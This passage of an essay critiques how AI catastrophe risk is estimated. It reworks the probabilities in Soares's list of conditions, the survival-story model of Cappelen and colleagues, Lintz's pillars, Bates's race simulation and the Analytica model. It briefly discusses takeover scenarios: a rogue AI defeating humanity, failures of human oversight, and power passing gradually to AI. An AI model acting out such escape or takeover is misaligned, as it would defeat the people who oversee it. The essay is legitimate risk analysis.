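None of this evidence is decisive yet. Soares expects the important dangers to appear suddenly as AI becomes more capable. If so, a good record with weaker systems would be little evidence about stronger ones.

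### A long list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing under his forum name, So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and listed about fifteen things that have to go right. Some concern the state of the world, such as a leading organisation having enough time to make its AI safe before a rival releases a dangerous one. Others concern the research, such as finding every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the organisation itself, whose managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure.

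Multiplying the chances for a list this long could understate the chance of survival, just as critics said Silver's six stages understated the chance of the nomination. Soares anticipated this objection and agreed that the items are correlated. Solving one problem would be evidence that people can solve the others, so the chance of survival must be higher than the product. He also accepted that, however many problems are added, the chance of survival cannot fall below the probability that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

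An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world will handle AI competently, in which case each of fifteen conditions has a 95% chance of being met. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. The average chance for a single condition is 54.5%, and raising that to the fifteenth power gives a 0.01% chance of survival. The correct figure is 4.6%, about 400 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the competent case. Soares's pessimism therefore depends much less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of human competence, which he supports by citing the American response to covid-19. He said that only a rapid improvement in how people deal with AI could overturn his whole argument.

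The list can also leave out steps that favour survival. One reader pointed out that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which he or she thought quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that evolution never selected human brains for science or mathematics, so machines should be able to surpass them by a wide margin. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practice against itself. That is good reason to expect AI to surpass people at many things, but Go has fixed rules and players cannot switch off their opponent. If a rogue AI had only a 50% chance of winning, a 90% risk of losing control would become a 45% risk of ruin.

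### How listing alternatives can inflate a probability

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls the case for AI quickly outperforming people at science "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Such an argument is more robust than a chain because refuting one item doesn't refute the others. But it has a weakness that mirrors the multiple-stage fallacy.

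Suppose something can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1%, for a total of 10%. Someone who feels that 1% is overconfident and assigns 5% to each will get 50%. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore makes the estimate for a long list of alternatives too high, just as it makes the estimate for a long chain too low. Tversky and Koehler's work on descriptions points to the same conclusion, since people find an event more likely when they see the ways it could happen spelled out.

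Treating events that share an assumption as independent makes it look too unlikely that all of them will happen and too likely that at least one will. For example, if ten routes to disaster each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 65%. But perhaps all ten depend on the same fact, which has a 20% chance of being true, and each has an independent 50% chance of leading to disaster if it is. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to disaster is only about 20%.

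This mistake is harder to notice than a badly built chain because people seldom add up alternatives explicitly. A writer who calls the case for something disjunctive, without giving any numbers, can leave readers with a strong impression that it is probable but no estimates to check.

### Survival stories

The four-safeguard model that Grossi examined comes from *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They start with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two main ways.

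In a "technical plateau", scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a "cultural plateau", people ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, humanity can survive through "alignment", because the systems' goals keep them from destroying it, or through "oversight", because people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to do so. By destruction, Cappelen and colleagues mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. Surviving that long is much harder than surviving until 2070, the end of the period Carlsmith considers. A ban, for example, would have to last for millennia while every country had something to gain from breaking it.

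To calculate the risk, they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance of success that five imaginary people give each story:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
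| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival, but their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ only by a factor of three. It also gives a range of 24% to 81% for the chance of destruction if each story has a probability between 5% and 25%, but the lower end should be 32%.

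Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. For instance, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. They think that focusing on survival shifts the burden of proof to optimists, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of criticizing other people's accounts of disaster.

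The arithmetic, however, favors the optimists. Despite its name, the taxonomy has the same structure as Carlsmith's chain, because destruction requires four failures in a row. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%, below the 5% threshold. Cappelen and colleagues allow for adding "other survival stories" but see no reason this would vindicate the strong optimist. That is fair, but adding stories could easily vindicate someone who puts the risk at 3%.

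*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, which Alex Lintz wrote after a conversation with Soares, uses some of the same factors but gets the opposite result. In his model, humanity must succeed at technical alignment research, at cautious decisions about using AI, and at coordination between developers. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of success is 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%, compared with 6.25% for the moderate optimist. However, Lintz says that people need "some sufficient combination" of the three, so a great success in one might make up for a weakness in another.

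Part of the contrast comes from the models' different definitions of alignment. Lintz treats it as a body of research that developers might or might not use. Cappelen and colleagues count it as successful only if the powerful systems that exist are safe, which requires both a working method and its adoption by all the important developers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a method and a 50% chance that all these developers then use it. The alignment story would have a 30% chance of success, and with the other stories still at 50%, the risk would be 8.75%. Because a single factor can combine several conditions that must all hold, a round 50% may hide the condition people would find hardest to believe.

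### Letting events happen in either order

In a second essay, for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, Bates complained that people who estimate AI risk put far more effort into refining their numbers than into questioning the structure of their estimates. He dropped one assumption to show the effect a structural change could have.

Bates compared a chain like Carlsmith's to a hurdles race with one runner, who destroys humanity after clearing every hurdle. The chain gives the probability that this runner finishes. But if there are other runners, the outcome depends on who finishes first. Researchers might learn how to make AI safe before an uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe, or another disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent world dictatorship, might come first.

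He simulated this race thousands of times, taking the dates from the survey he had used in his first essay. He kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that only the change in structure could affect the result. The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The fall comes from the spread of the dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and the solution in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The solution is still five years late at the median, but it comes first in three of the nine combinations and so prevents a third of the catastrophes.

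Part of the reduction comes from simulated worlds in which another disaster happened first, so not all of it represents greater safety. Bates also treated alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which he recognised was unrealistic. There may be some double counting too, because a respondent who had already allowed for a timely solution when estimating the chance of catastrophe would have its effect subtracted twice.

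His main point holds despite these problems, since a plausible change in structure moved the estimate by a third without changing any probabilities. But the direction of the change depended on his choice to add competitors that could prevent an AI catastrophe. If he had instead taken 9.8% as the risk from one AI project and added four more independent projects with the same risk, the total would have risen to 40%.

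### Combining a chain with other evidence

Also in 2023, a group of modellers built an interactive model of Carlsmith's six premises in Analytica, Lumina's modelling software. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of his reviewers. They can then combine the result with the outside view, forecasters' term for judging a prediction by how similar predictions have turned out.

The model has five such comparisons. One is how humans came to dominate less intelligent animals, which suggests that AI might do the same to us. Two others are the records of past predictions of human extinction and of forecasts about new technology, neither of which has been good. The remaining two concern the accuracy of long-range forecasting in general and the likelihood that we live in the most important century in history. The modellers also warn that people often mistake a warning that something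 will happen "unless we act" for a prediction that it will happen, so their estimates leave out what people will do in response.

Users decide how much weight each kind of evidence gets. If the chain gives 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and a user gives the chain three times as much weight, the weighted average is 4%; with equal weights it is 3%. The weights are a matter of judgement, but they are visible, so someone who disagrees can change them.

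The model also showed how the median can mislead when estimates are uncertain. When its builders made Carlsmith's probabilities more uncertain, the median risk dropped from 5% to about 0.75%, much as the headline figure had in Bates's first essay. But if survival is what requires several successes, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, so the world seems more dangerous. For example, with two steps that are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the median risk is 9% if the steps lead to catastrophe and 91% if they lead to survival. The uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged in both cases. The modellers call the apparent change in risk an illusion, and they are right, because our uncertainty cannot make the world safer or more dangerous depending on how we describe the steps.

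They thought that people should be uncertain about the structure itself, and suggested running a model like Lintz's alongside Carlsmith's. Suppose someone assigns 90% to the view that catastrophe has six requirements and 10% to the view that survival does, with every requirement at 60%. The average probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 95.3% = 13.7%. The ordinary mean is right here because only one of the two structures can be correct. A 10% doubt about the structure has roughly tripled the estimate. Changing a single probability in the original chain could not do that, since raising one from 60% to 100% gives only 7.8%.

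Averaging over two structures does not help if both include the same unnecessary step. Participants at a workshop on the model thought that Carlsmith's stage of a trillion dollars of damage fitted some scenarios badly, such as people handing over power to AI gradually and legally, without a disaster. Carlsmith considers the stage part of practically any catastrophe, which is true if losing all power counts as damage. But someone who imagines explosions and crashed markets will give the stage too low a probability.

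### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody can list every possible structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for the ones that nobody has thought of. A calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

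In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so the true probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the reported figure.

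Serious flaws in papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

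Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before an American collider opened, physicists calculated that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Part of the safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody could have observed anything else, since a destroyed planet has no observers. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but for five years the safety case had been weaker than people believed.

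Chains about AI are much easier to doubt than physics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditions and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Suppose there is an 80% chance that their conditions are the right ones in the right arrangement. If they are not, suppose the chance of transformative AGI by then is 10%, roughly the lowest figure that the two gave for the contest's judges. The result is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.3%, nearly six times the original estimate. Other assumptions give:

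| Chance that the argument is sound | 1% if unsound | 10% if unsound | 30% if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 15.2% |

In the worked example, the possibility that the argument is unsound contributes 2 of the 2.3 percentage points. If better research on the ten conditions doubled their product from 0.4% to 0.8%, the result would rise only to 2.6%. Refining a chain's factors therefore changes the result little when the chain's answer is this low.

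The formula has much less effect on a moderate estimate. With the same 80% and 10%, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 6.1%. It lowers very high estimates, so Soares's 77% becomes 63%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can raise or lower a probability, but they focus on raising very low estimates because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

P(X given unsound) is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders we have "very little idea" what it should be. For AI, it is someone's opinion of the risk without the chain, so the estimate still depends on the direct judgement it was meant to replace. Also, most arguments are neither entirely sound nor entirely unsound. A chain with one unnecessary step is wrong but still informative, and replacing it with an unrelated guess would discard useful information.

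A better remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail for there to be any danger. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate. The second was that if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth. The third was that even if both of these arguments were wrong, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would long ago have destroyed dense stars, which still exist.

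Estimates of AI risk have little support of this kind. Carlsmith's reviewers, the superforecasters, Bates's respondents and the Analytica model all used his six premises or an adaptation of them. Even close agreement among their answers would be little evidence that these were the right premises to multiply.
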